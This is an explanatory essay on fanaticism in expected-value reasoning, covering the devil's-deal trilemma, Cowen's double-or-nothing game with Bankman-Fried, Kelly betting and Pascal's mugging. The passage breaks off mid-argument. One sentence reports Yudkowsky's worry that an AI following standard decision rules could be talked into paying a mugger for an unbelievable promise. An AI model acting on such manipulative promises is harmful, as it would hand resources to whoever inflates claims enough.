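# Fanatical Expected-Value Reasoning and How It Could Squander the Future

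## What fanatical expected-value reasoning is and what it could cost

In decision theory and ethics, fanaticism is the view that even the tiniest chance of a large enough good can be better than the certainty of a modest one. It follows from two ideas that many people accept separately. One is that we should compare risky options by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, and the other is that there is no limit to how good the world could be. Anyone who holds both must accept that, in some possible circumstances, a civilization with a good and secure future ought to stake all of it on a gamble that will almost certainly fail.

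The problem is related to Pascal's wager and to eighteenth-century puzzles about games of chance, but the recent interest comes mostly from practical ethics. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) connects it to the question of whether people with limited money and time should make modest improvements that they are confident of, such as reducing the burden of infectious disease, or try to raise very slightly the probability of a flourishing long-term future.

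### Expected value and utility

A *prospect* is an option together with its possible outcomes and the probability of each. To find the *expected value* of a prospect, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a rescue service can save 10 people for certain, or attempt a different rescue that has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. If every life saved counts equally, the sums are:

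- Safe bet: 1 × 10 = 10 lives
- Long shot: (0.01 × 2,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 20 lives

The long shot has twice the expected value, although 99 times out of 100 it saves no one. It is easier to accept when the choice is repeated many times. Over a thousand independent choices, the long shots would save about 20,000 people in all and the safe bets 10,000. This reasoning becomes less reassuring as the probability shrinks, because at one chance in a billion billion no one will ever face enough similar choices for the results to approach the average.

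Value is how good an outcome is, while *utility* here means the number whose expectation an agent maximizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or choosing well given one's ends. The theory requires an agent to maximize the expectation of some utility function, but that function need not rise in proportion to value. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. The safe bet of saving 10 people then has an expected utility of √10, or about 3.16, and the long shot, a 1% chance of saving 2,000, has an expected utility of 0.01 × √2,000, or about 0.45, so she saves the ten. She can still agree that saving 2,000 people is 200 times as good as saving 10, because her utility function also reflects her aversion to risk.

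Risk aversion of this kind only raises the number of lives the long shot must offer to save. The square-root agent still prefers the unlikely rescue once it would save more than 100,000 people. To reject it at that probability no matter how many people it would save, she would need a utility function with an upper bound, which creates problems of its own.

### Fanaticism and its opposite

The usual definition concerns finite payoffs only. Fanaticism holds that for any sure gain, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite payoff such that getting it with that probability is better than the sure gain. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the same view recklessness, and they show how quickly it follows from expected value when value is unlimited:

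1. Take a sure gain of value *v* and a probability *p* above zero. Since value has no limit, some finite payoff is worth more than 1/*p* times as much as the sure gain.
2. The expected value of that payoff at probability *p* is therefore more than *p* × (1/*p*) × *v*, which equals *v*, so the long shot is better.

If the sure gain is 10 lives and the gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of paying off, the gamble has the higher expected value whenever its payoff exceeds 10 million lives. Someone who ranks prospects by expected value avoids fanaticism if and only if there is a limit on how valuable an outcome can be.

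Because of the order of the terms in the definition, a fanatic has to think only that some prize would be big enough to make a long shot worth taking. She need not think that every long shot on offer is worth taking, or that any particular prize is big enough, and she may never encounter one that is. The definition also doesn't mention infinite goods. As Kowalczyk points out in *Saving Fanaticism*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom originally used the word for a preference for any chance of an infinite good over every finite good, which Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. Fanaticism about harms means accepting a certain and serious loss to avoid a tiny risk of something sufficiently terrible.

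Anti-fanaticism is the view that sufficiently small probabilities must get only limited weight, whatever the stakes. On this view, there is some good and some small probability such that a rational agent would keep the good rather than trade it for that probability of anything at all. One can reject fanaticism without accepting anti-fanaticism by adopting permissivism, the view that rationality requires neither attitude.

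Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts a weaker principle, *stochastic dominance*. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives an example in which prospects A and B each have a 50% chance of saving one life, but otherwise A saves three and B saves two. Both are certain to save at least one life and equally likely to save at least two, but only A might save three, so A is better. The principle is hard to deny because applying it never requires trading probability against size. For the same reason, it does not settle the rescue case above, where the safe bet is more likely to save at least 10 people but the long shot is more likely to save at least 11.

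### Why value might have no limit

The proof of fanaticism depends on value being unlimited. The simplest reason to believe that it is unlimited is that a good life does not become less good because other people have good lives too. If the ten-billionth happy life adds as much value to the world as the first, then adding more such lives can raise the total without limit. Beckstead and Thomas observe that total utilitarianism, which measures the goodness of a world by the sum of wellbeing in it, has this consequence, and that giving priority to the badly off or also caring about equality does not automatically bring in a limit. Even Barrett (2024), who attacks the arguments for fanaticism in *In Defence of Moderation*, treats it as morally arbitrary to count one happy life for less than the one before it. The case is stronger for suffering, since another year of misery does not seem any less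 bad because many such years came before it.

Some philosophers think that certain goods have only limited value, however much of them there is. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams's 1973 work as the classic statement of the view that extra years of happy life have limited value for the person who lives them. They doubt this view, and they find the same claim less plausible for other goods. Even if there is a limit on how much one person can gain from living longer, that wouldn't settle whether the value of adding more people is limited.

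Many decision theorists cap utility instead. Kosonen notes that the standard sets of axioms for expected utility theory typically require bounded utilities. Someone who follows them can accept that a trillion good lives are a thousand times as good as a billion and still refuse to gamble as though they were. So the central question is often whether an agent who cares about how good the world is may let her willingness to take risks for more good level off, even though the good itself keeps increasing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

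### One chance in a googol

Fanaticism is unsettling even when only one person bears the risk. Kosonen (2025), in *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism*, imagines a potion that almost certainly kills the drinker at once but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving them a trillion years of happy life. On average, the potion gives a thousand years of happy life, far more than anyone now expects to live.

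In Tarsney's collective version, humanity faces the choice instead of the drinker. It can guarantee a very good future for all sentient life on Earth, with large populations enjoying prosperity, justice and happiness for hundreds of millions of years. Or it can take a gamble with one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of an even better future, and otherwise everyone dies immediately. If fanaticism is true, the gamble is the right choice if the better future is good enough. Tarsney expects most people to judge that no future, however good, could make the gamble right.

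Suppose the guaranteed future in the example contains ten billion people per century for 500 million years, or 5 × 10¹⁶ lives. Counting only lives, and treating them as equally good, the better future would have to contain more than 5 × 10¹¹⁶ of them. Tarsney quotes an estimate by Bostrom that an interstellar civilization could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form, which is more than sixty orders of magnitude too few. But even 10⁵² possible lives would lead to a troubling choice, because someone maximizing the expected number of lives would give up the guaranteed future for any chance better than about one in 2 × 10³⁵.

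Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the intuition against such choices. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, distrusts it because people tend to conflate very small probabilities. Kowalczyk argues that the reluctance can be reasonable even if fanaticism is true. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has one chance in 80 quadrillion of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number saved is 1.25, which beats saving one person for certain. But if the expert's estimate could be off by as little as one in 100 quadrillion, the true expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, and a sensible person would be unsure which option was better. This explains suspicion of real long shots well. It explains less well why people remain reluctant in the googol choice, where the odds are stipulated, and Barrett reports that reflection only strengthens the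 conviction that fanaticism is wrong.

### How a future could be lost

The googol gamble is a single all-or-nothing bet. Losing it would end everything at once, but a society could at least see the bet for what it was, debate it, and refuse.

A series of bets can lead to the same result even if no single bet looks fanatical. Suppose a civilization can repeatedly take a bet with a 99.9% chance of making its future ten times as valuable and a 0.1% chance of destroying it. Each bet multiplies expected value by 9.99, and even a cautious person may find it reasonable. After 1,000 bets, the civilization has about a 37% chance of still existing. After 10,000, that chance is roughly one in 22,000, but the expected value is higher than ever because the future would be so valuable in the unlikely case that the civilization survives.

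Fanatical reasoning can also waste resources without causing a catastrophe. In an example of Barrett's, a donor can give a large sum either to an anti-malaria charity that will certainly save a thousand lives, or to research on a mythical substance that has a one in 10¹⁸ chance of producing a future with 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives. Suppose a society faces this choice every year and always funds the research, and each project has the same independent chance of success. After a million years, it has let a billion people die whom it could have saved, and the probability that even one project has worked is about one in a trillion. Barrett thinks infinite payoffs make the problem worse, because a consistent fanatic would constantly look for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value, whatever else needed doing.

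Diversion of this sort may be hard for the people involved to recognize, because real long shots seldom resemble Barrett's. Tarsney points out that a vote slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, rather than turning certain defeat into a slim hope of victory. Money spent on preventing human extinction likewise slightly raises an already substantial chance of survival. If humanity survives, no one can tell whether the money made the difference, so a hopeless programme could run for a very long time without appearing to fail.

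A defender of expected-value reasoning has a partial answer to all three dangers. A rich and lasting civilization will have many more chances to do good than a ruined one, so survival has a great deal of expected value, and a careful calculation will often favour protecting it. This is a good reason to doubt many particular gambles, but it doesn't rule out gambling in principle. If the value of carrying on safely is finite, then by the definition of fanaticism, however small the chance of winning, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. The defender may also argue that losing such a bet isn't a waste, because the bet was the better prospect when the civilization made it. Much of the disagreement is about whether a high expected value can justify a near-certain loss when almost all of that value comes from one very unlikely outcome.

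Caution can squander the future too. Beckstead and Thomas use "timidity" to mean refusing, in some cases, to accept a slightly lower chance of a payoff no matter how much larger the payoff becomes. A timid civilization might turn down a vastly better future to avoid an extra 0.1% risk to the one it has. Barrett changes the research example so that the project has a 90% chance of producing the 10²⁷ lives, which makes funding it seem plainly right. But if value or utility has an upper limit, and the world already has nearly that much, saving the thousand lives can still rank higher. A rule that prevents absurd gambles may therefore also forbid excellent ones, so any proposed cure for fanaticism has to be judged partly by the good futures it would reject.

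### The camps

Among fanaticism's defenders, Wilkinson argues that avoiding it leads to severe problems, such as rankings that depend on remote events no one can affect, even in ancient Egypt. Zachary Goodsell, in *Decision theory unbound* (2024), aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory, and Kowalczyk defends a fanaticism limited to cases of rescuing people from death. On the other side, Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton propose ignoring sufficiently small probabilities, Dylan Balfour stresses how counterintuitive expected-value reasoning becomes when applied to existential risk, and Bottomley and Williamson look for a way to take risks seriously without fanaticism. Others fall between the two sides. Jeffrey Russell finds that plausible general principles count against fanaticism, while restricted versions of the same principles support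 it. Beckstead and Thomas describe the problems with both recklessness and timidity without endorsing either. Tarsney, in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.

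## The devil's deals and double or nothing, where favourable bets end in ruin

The civilization that keeps staking its future at a 0.1% risk of destruction is like the dying person in a story by Beckstead and Thomas. God gives her a ticket that she can exchange for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 10-year ticket that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. She keeps accepting, and an hour later she has made 50,000 trades.

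| Trades | Years if the ticket works | Chance that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 9.99 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% | 9 × 10⁹⁹ |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.7% | 7 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ |

Each trade looks excellent because it takes away only a thousandth of whatever chance she has left. Even after 692 trades, the ticket is more likely than not to work. But although the devil never lies to her and she never misjudges a probability, the whole series exchanges a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that same night. Hardly anyone would make that exchange in one step.

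A dying person might reasonably lose interest in living ten times longer once they have already been offered an enormously long life. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Francis therefore changes the payoff to the number of other people's lives saved. This makes the trades harder to refuse, because it is hard to see why saving nine million more people should matter less once a million are safe.

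### Why one of three things must go

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Any way of ranking prospects, they prove, must have at least one of these features:

- **Fanaticism**, in the sense already defined.
- **Timidity:** however strictly we define a "slight" reduction in probability, there is some payoff and some slight reduction in its chance that no finite increase in the payoff can make up for.
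- **Non-transitivity:** there are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

Someone who refuses the devil's trades because a 0.1% drop in her chance of winning is too much to lose is not yet timid in this sense. The devil can instead offer trades that lower her chance by 0.0001%, and if she would accept those for a large enough prize, he can still lead her to almost certain ruin by offering more of them.

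To prove the result, suppose that someone is not timid and has transitive preferences. Let (*x*, *p*) be the prospect of getting payoff *x* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing.

1. Take any sure payoff *x*₀ and any tiny probability *p*.
2. Because she is not timid, there is some size of reduction that a larger payoff can always make up for. Let it be 0.1%. Then some payoff *x*₁ makes (*x*₁, 0.999) better than (*x*₀, 1).
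3. For the same reason, some payoff *x*₂ makes (*x*₂, 0.999²) better than (*x*₁, 0.999), and so on down.
4. A finite number of these reductions, with a smaller one at the end if necessary, brings the probability to *p*. Reaching one in a million takes about 13,800 steps, and reaching one in a googol takes about 230,000.
5. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the first, so some finite payoff at probability *p* is better than *x*₀ for certain. Since *x*₀ and *p* could have been anything, she is a fanatic.

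Under the definition of timidity, the reductions never have to shrink so much near some level that the series approaches it without passing it. Once the probability is close enough to the level, one slight reduction reaches it and another goes below.

This proof assumes only that a big enough prize can make up for a slight extra risk, and that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Unlike the simpler argument for fanaticism, it does not assume expected value or unlimited value, and it does not specify how much better one outcome is than another.

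The argument also works for harms. Imagine someone who faces 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of misery with a probability below one in 10²¹. The devil repeatedly offers to cut the misery to a tenth if she accepts a probability about 0.1% higher than before, and each trade seems generous. After 50,000 trades, she faces a year of misery for certain. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, less plausible here.

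Philosophers call arguments like this spectrum arguments because they connect two very different cases by a series of small steps. Beckstead and Thomas cite Larry Temkin's 2012 survey of them. The best-known examples trade quality for quantity, as when a life gets slightly less good but much longer at each step. One can resist those by claiming that at some point more quantity can't make up for lower quality, so that no amount of mild pleasure equals a great achievement. It is harder to claim a similar cutoff for probability, which runs smoothly from one to zero with no natural boundary between high and low.

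### Refusing a trade, or refusing the chain

The obvious reply is that at least one of the trades is not an improvement. Suppose the dying woman's utility for *y* years of life is *y*/(*y* + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. She makes six trades, which give her a 99.4% chance of a million years, and refuses the seventh. A million years already has more than 99.9% of the highest utility she could ever get, so no number of extra years could make up for losing a thousandth of her chance. She does well by stopping there, but if the payoffs were lives saved, refusing the seventh trade however many it promised would be much harder to defend.

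Ignoring small probabilities is also timid, but on its own it stops the devil much too late. If she places no limit on value and ignores anything less likely than one in a million, she makes 13,808 trades before she refuses. By then her ticket has almost exactly a one-in-a-million chance of working. Beckstead and Thomas point out that any cut-off permits long shots just above it, which are hardly less objectionable than those just below.

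Whatever rule she uses, it seems that some trade must be the first bad one, and any choice of that trade looks arbitrary. Beckstead and Thomas mention vagueness as a possible answer. Perhaps there is no exact trade at which the series turns bad, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. That would excuse her for being unable to name the trade, but timidity would still imply that somewhere in the series a slight loss of probability outweighs any gain. It would also still have its other problems, such as letting events in unreachable galaxies affect what she should do here.

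Someone who denies transitivity can agree that every trade is an improvement and still say that the last ticket is no better than the first. This fits most people's first reactions to the story. Francis finds it unattractive, asking how the last deal could fail to be better than the first if the deals keep getting better. Denying transitivity also gives poor guidance. If the last ticket is worse than the first, and she can choose from all 50,001 tickets at once, then for each ticket there is a better one, and she has no reason to settle on any of them. After the 50,000th trade she would give up a little to get her original year back, and the devil could then start the trades again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they concede that their arguments could reasonably make someone more confident in doing so, since the arguments raise new problems for the alternatives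 but none for denying transitivity.

It is also harder than it looks to stay undecided. Suppose she gives some credence to a fanatical theory of value and some to a timid one, and treats this uncertainty like any other, by maximizing expected utility. Suppose too that she never goes against a judgement on which all her theories agree. By a theorem of John Harsanyi's, her own utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

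*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, with every weight above zero.

Suppose someone unsure which moral theory is right adds up the theories' value functions, weighted by her credence in each. If all the theories agree that the payoffs are good, and one function has no upper limit, the sum has none either. So any credence at all in the fanatical theory makes her a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas think one could reasonably take this as an objection to handling moral uncertainty this way. She could instead follow the theory she finds most likely, but she would then ignore the others completely.

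### Putting the formal theory down

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would reject the demand for a general theory. Schwitzgebel (2024), *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, adds a fourth option to the trilemma, which is to stop using formal decision theory when the values become huge. He compares decision theory to a scientific model. Physicists have not reconciled quantum mechanics with general relativity, but they do not conclude that they must apply both to every problem. People made rational choices long before anyone had axioms for them, and many enthusiasts for formal theory already admit that it fails when expectations are infinite. Schwitzgebel thinks we may disregard the theory's recommendations below some vague level of improbability, which he declines to specify.

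In the comments on the post, Richard Yetter Chappell objected that the problem doesn't depend on formality. Any settled disposition about what to do at each of the devil's offers is timid, fanatical or non-transitive, whether or not the person writes it down as a theory. Chappell suspected that Schwitzgebel was giving up on what one ought to do. Schwitzgebel answered that it is reasonable not to commit oneself in advance. He would take the ticket for 10 years and refuse the one for 10⁵⁰⁰, but a life of 10⁵⁰⁰ years is so hard to conceive that he isn't sure he understands the offer, or that the person living at the end of it would still be him. *Puzzles for Some*, a reply to Chappell on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly treats the paradox as a problem for people drawn to very formal theories, which make extra assumptions that others may reject.

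Chappell seems right about the logic, because the proof applies to any complete ranking of the tickets, however someone arrives at it. Schwitzgebel offers a reason not to have a complete ranking. Going without one is sensible for a private person who will never be offered such tickets. On the devil's terms, the ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰ years would still have a 61% chance of working, so the size of the prize prompts Schwitzgebel's doubts well before the probability becomes small. A society that had to decide in advance how much risk to its survival it would accept for a much larger future could not postpone the question so easily, and would have little trouble understanding the early offers.

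### Double or nothing with the Earth

Few people have publicly defended anything like the devil's bargain. The best known is Sam Bankman-Fried, who in January 2022 was the billionaire head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. In a podcast interview recorded that month, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means ranking prospects by expected welfare alone. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

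Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first said he was assuming that the two Earths could not interact. Otherwise, people might eventually have colonized the second place anyway, so the copy would not double the total value. He also asked how anyone could know that these were the odds, but he was willing to set these doubts aside and discuss the hypothetical.

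When Cowen objected that continued play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied, "Well, not necessarily," and said it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence". He never said outright that he would play every round, but he did not turn the game down or name a point at which he would stop. Asked whether utilitarianism had any implications he couldn't accept, he gave no definite limit. He singled out infinity, where he said expected values become very hard to use and nobody has a good account of what to do.

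Each round of the game multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 and the chance of survival by 0.51.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if anything is left | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 2 in 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 |
| 100 | 6 in 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

After 100 rounds, the expected stake has grown to about 7.2 times its original size, but all of that expectation comes from an outcome with a probability of about 6 in 10³⁰. Bankman-Fried was right that the enormously valuable existence is possible, but it is about as likely as correctly calling 97 fair coin tosses in a row.

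Even by her own standard, a risk-neutral player has no best plan. A plan to stop after *n* rounds has an expected value of 1.02ⁿ Earths, so a plan to stop one round later is always better. But never stopping is the worst plan of all, because she then loses everything with probability 1.

A person with ordinary risk aversion would refuse this game. If her utility is the square root of the number of Earths, one round has an expected utility of 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for leaving the Earth alone. But if her utility were likewise the square root of the number of years, she would still accept all 50,000 of the devil's trades, because each one multiplies her expected utility by 0.999 × √10, or about 3.16. The devil's deals are a harder problem than Cowen's game because the danger in each deal is small enough for a cautious person to accept, while each round of Cowen's game is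 alarmingly dangerous.

Over many independent attempts, a rescue service's results approach the average, but repetition has the opposite effect here. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) illustrates this with a coin toss that adds 50% to a stake on heads and removes 40% on tails. If a person places many separate bets of the same size at once, she can expect to gain about 5% overall. If she carries the whole stake from one toss to the next, one head and one tail leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had, and over a long series her wealth almost certainly dwindles to nothing. Similarly, if a thousand unconnected Earths each played Cowen's game once, there would probably be slightly more than a thousand Earths afterwards, but a single civilization that played it a thousand times would almost certainly be left with nothing.

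### From the Earth to money

Bankman-Fried applied a milder version of this reasoning to his own career. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, he said that doing good has no diminishing returns: "more good is more good." He thought donors could spend at least 100 billion dollars before running out of good uses for money, and that someone in his position should therefore take large risks. He had started FTX even though he gave it only a 20% chance of any success. Nick Beckstead, who was running his foundation at the time of the interview, knew the devil's deals very well.

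FTX collapsed that November, and 80,000 Hours withdrew its praise of Bankman-Fried. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen 2024) sets the old exchange beside a remark by the judge, who described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". The judge's description leaves out Bankman-Fried's qualifications. The judge also said that the customers' funds were not Bankman-Fried's to use. Using them was a separate wrong, because someone can be risk-neutral about the good of the world without thinking that she may gamble with other people's deposits.

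The collapse of one company, FTX, cannot show which attitude to risk is correct. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, thinks the firm acted on its founder's stated views about risk, for instance by borrowing against a token it had issued itself. Constantin also disputes the founder's premise about money, because a large donor has to fund many projects and will naturally choose the best ones first, so the second billion dollars does less good than the first. This is a strong reason for philanthropists to be cautious with their money, but it does not apply to Cowen's game, in which the prize is a second Earth and two Earths are assumed to be twice as good as one.

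### What the Kelly criterion leaves open

A professional gambler would say that the mistake in double or nothing is the size of the stake. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable private wire and can bet on them at even money. If she stakes everything each time, she maximizes her expected capital, but she is certain to go broke if she continues indefinitely. Kelly therefore worked out how fast her capital grows if she always stakes a fixed fraction *f* of it:

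1. A win multiplies her capital by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so after *W* wins and *L* losses she has (1 + *f*)ᵂ × (1 − *f*)ᴸ times what she started with.
2. In the long run, the share of bets she wins approaches *q*, the probability of winning. The growth rate per bet therefore approaches *q* log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *f*).
3. This rate is highest when *f* = 2*q* − 1.

At Cowen's odds, *q* is 0.51 and the best stake is 2%. Staking 2% is much safer than staking everything, but it gives up most of the expected profit. After 100 rounds, the expected gain is about 4%, compared with more than 600% for a gambler who stakes everything. A gambler who stakes 2% typically needs about 3,500 rounds to double her money. If she raises her stake above roughly 4%, her capital will typically shrink, even though every bet is in her favour.

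Bankman-Fried knew Kelly's rule and thought that altruists should often bet more than it recommends. *On Kelly and altruism* reproduces a Twitter thread in which he considered a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Under Kelly's rule, someone with $100,000 would stake about $10,000, but he said he would stake more like $50,000. He would keep the rest, rather than go double or nothing, because a person who loses everything can never bet again. This reason is weaker than it looks for someone who is truly risk-neutral. If later bets pay in proportion to the stake, as they do for Kelly's gambler, her expected capital is still highest when she stakes everything every time. Holding money back helps her only if some later opportunities need a modest sum and would gain little from a larger one.

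Kelly noted that his result requires that the gambler can reinvest her winnings and choose how much to stake. If she may bet only one dollar a week and may not reinvest, Kelly says, she should maximize her expected winnings on each bet. If the game ends after a fixed number of rounds, the right stake depends on how she values being broke compared with having a fortune. A civilization confined to one planet cannot put 2% of its existence at risk and keep the other 98% safe. One spread over many independent worlds perhaps could, which would be a reason to spread out before gambling.

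Even where the rule does apply, it cannot refute someone who cares only about expected value. The Kelly gambler will almost certainly end up richer than a rival who always stakes some other fraction. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, Samuelson (2011) objected that being virtually certain to finish ahead doesn't make a strategy best for everyone, because the rare cases in which the rival wins may matter enormously. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly betting, partly because it maximizes the median result, but accepts that the objection is correct in theory. The fanatic already accepts that she will almost certainly lose, and she bets anyway because she thinks rare, enormous wins should count in full.

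People often justify Kelly's rule by giving the gambler a logarithmic utility function, so that every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of utility. Kelly did not argue this way, and such a function protects poorly against extreme gambles. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a person with this utility function would refuse any bet that might leave her with nothing, even if the risk were one in a googol and the prize were a perfect world. If she always has something to fall back on, she no longer has this problem, but she becomes fanatical because logarithms have no upper limit. Suppose she can have ten units of wealth for certain (a utility of 1) or take a gamble that leaves her with one unit if she loses (a utility of 0). A one-in-a-million chance of a fortune is better once the fortune exceeds 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ units. That amount is absurd but finite, which is enough to meet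 the definition of fanaticism.

Logarithmic utility protects the dying woman only if the devil's prizes grow slowly enough. If her utility is log₁₀(1 + years), she stops after about 1,000 of his original trades, with a 37% chance of a very long life. Suppose he instead multiplies the number of zeros by ten each time, offering 10 years, then 10¹⁰, then 10¹⁰⁰. Each trade now multiplies her expected utility by about 9.99, and she accepts all 50,000. Constantin makes the same point about games of chance.

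## Pascal's mugging, or paying for an unbelievable promise

In the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a small sum and promises something enormous in return, without any evidence that he can deliver it. The dying woman knows her odds at every step, and the devil keeps his word. The stranger's victim has to estimate the probability herself, and the stranger can make the promise as large as he likes.

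The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post in which a man demands five dollars and threatens that, unless he gets it, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat that step, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, more than seven trillion layers high, and the man's number has four arrows. Suppose the probability that his story is true is a decimal point, then enough zeros to fill a book as long as the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability would still leave it practically unchanged.

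Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he could not say which principle of good reasoning justified refusing. He worried that an AI built to follow the standard rules would lack the human instinct to dismiss the man.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the problem as a dialogue with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he tries to talk Pascal out of a wallet containing 10 livres:

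1. He offers to come back the next day with double the money, and then with ten times as much. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep such a promise at one in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, but Pascal replies that he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100.
2. The mugger now claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will also keep any promise he makes, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶).
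3. Pascal values his 10 livres at one happy day, so a promise of 10¹⁶ days would be a fair trade. The mugger offers 10¹⁸. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, less the one day that the wallet is worth, and Pascal hands it over.

Pascal was safe as long as he thought the mugger was less likely to keep a larger promise. He lost his wallet because he gave the same probability for every promise, however large, which let the mugger calculate how much to promise.

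*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who refuses to do this. He puts the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss at 1 in 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000), so no single promise is worth even a millionth of a day. But the mugger has a boss, who arranges that whenever the mugger promises *x* days, 2ˣ colleagues silently promise the same. Pascal had guessed that the chance of a promise of exactly *x* days was 1/2ˣ, and the number of colleagues cancels that out. His expected gain becomes a sum that grows without limit, even after he divides it by 10¹⁸ because the story about the boss is so implausible. He can protect himself by using a probability that falls exponentially as the promise grows, but his only reason to choose it is that it lets him keep his wallet.

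### Large numbers with short descriptions

Under Solomonoff induction, one popular account of how to assign probabilities, a sceptic can't make the probability as low as she needs. Solomonoff induction is a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. It gives each hypothesis a *prior*, a probability before any evidence comes in, which halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes the hypothesis. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at about one in a million.

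This penalty is severe by everyday standards, but a short program can describe something enormous. The penalty cancels a promise of *N* lives only if the mugger's story takes at least log₂ *N* bits to specify.

| Lives promised | A short way to write the number | Bits needed to cancel the promise |
|---|---|---|
| A billion | 10⁹ | 30 |
| A googol | 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 |
| A googolplex | 10^(10¹⁰⁰) | more than 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |
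| 3↑↑↑3 | five symbols | too many to write out in decimal |

In a later essay, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky accepts that a full description of the magician, his motives and the laws of his home universe might well need more than 332 bits, in which case the penalty would cancel an offer of a googol lives. For the same reason, he thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real problem, since he would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below one in 10¹⁸. But the penalty could cancel an offer of a googolplex lives only if the description needed on the order of a googol bits, and nobody can plausibly say that it does. If it needs 10,000, its prior is about one in 10³⁰¹⁰, and dividing a googolplex by that removes 3,010 of its googol zeros.

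The mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that the trouble goes beyond one bad bargain. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, models the world as an unknown rule that turns each input, such as an action, into an output. The agent has tried only finitely many inputs. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives some probability above zero to every computable rule that fits what she has seen.
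- These probabilities have a computable floor, which means that a program could calculate, for each rule, a positive number that its probability is at least as high as. A prior that halves with each bit of length has such a floor.
- Her utility function has no limit, and its size is always at least that of some computable function that also has no limit.

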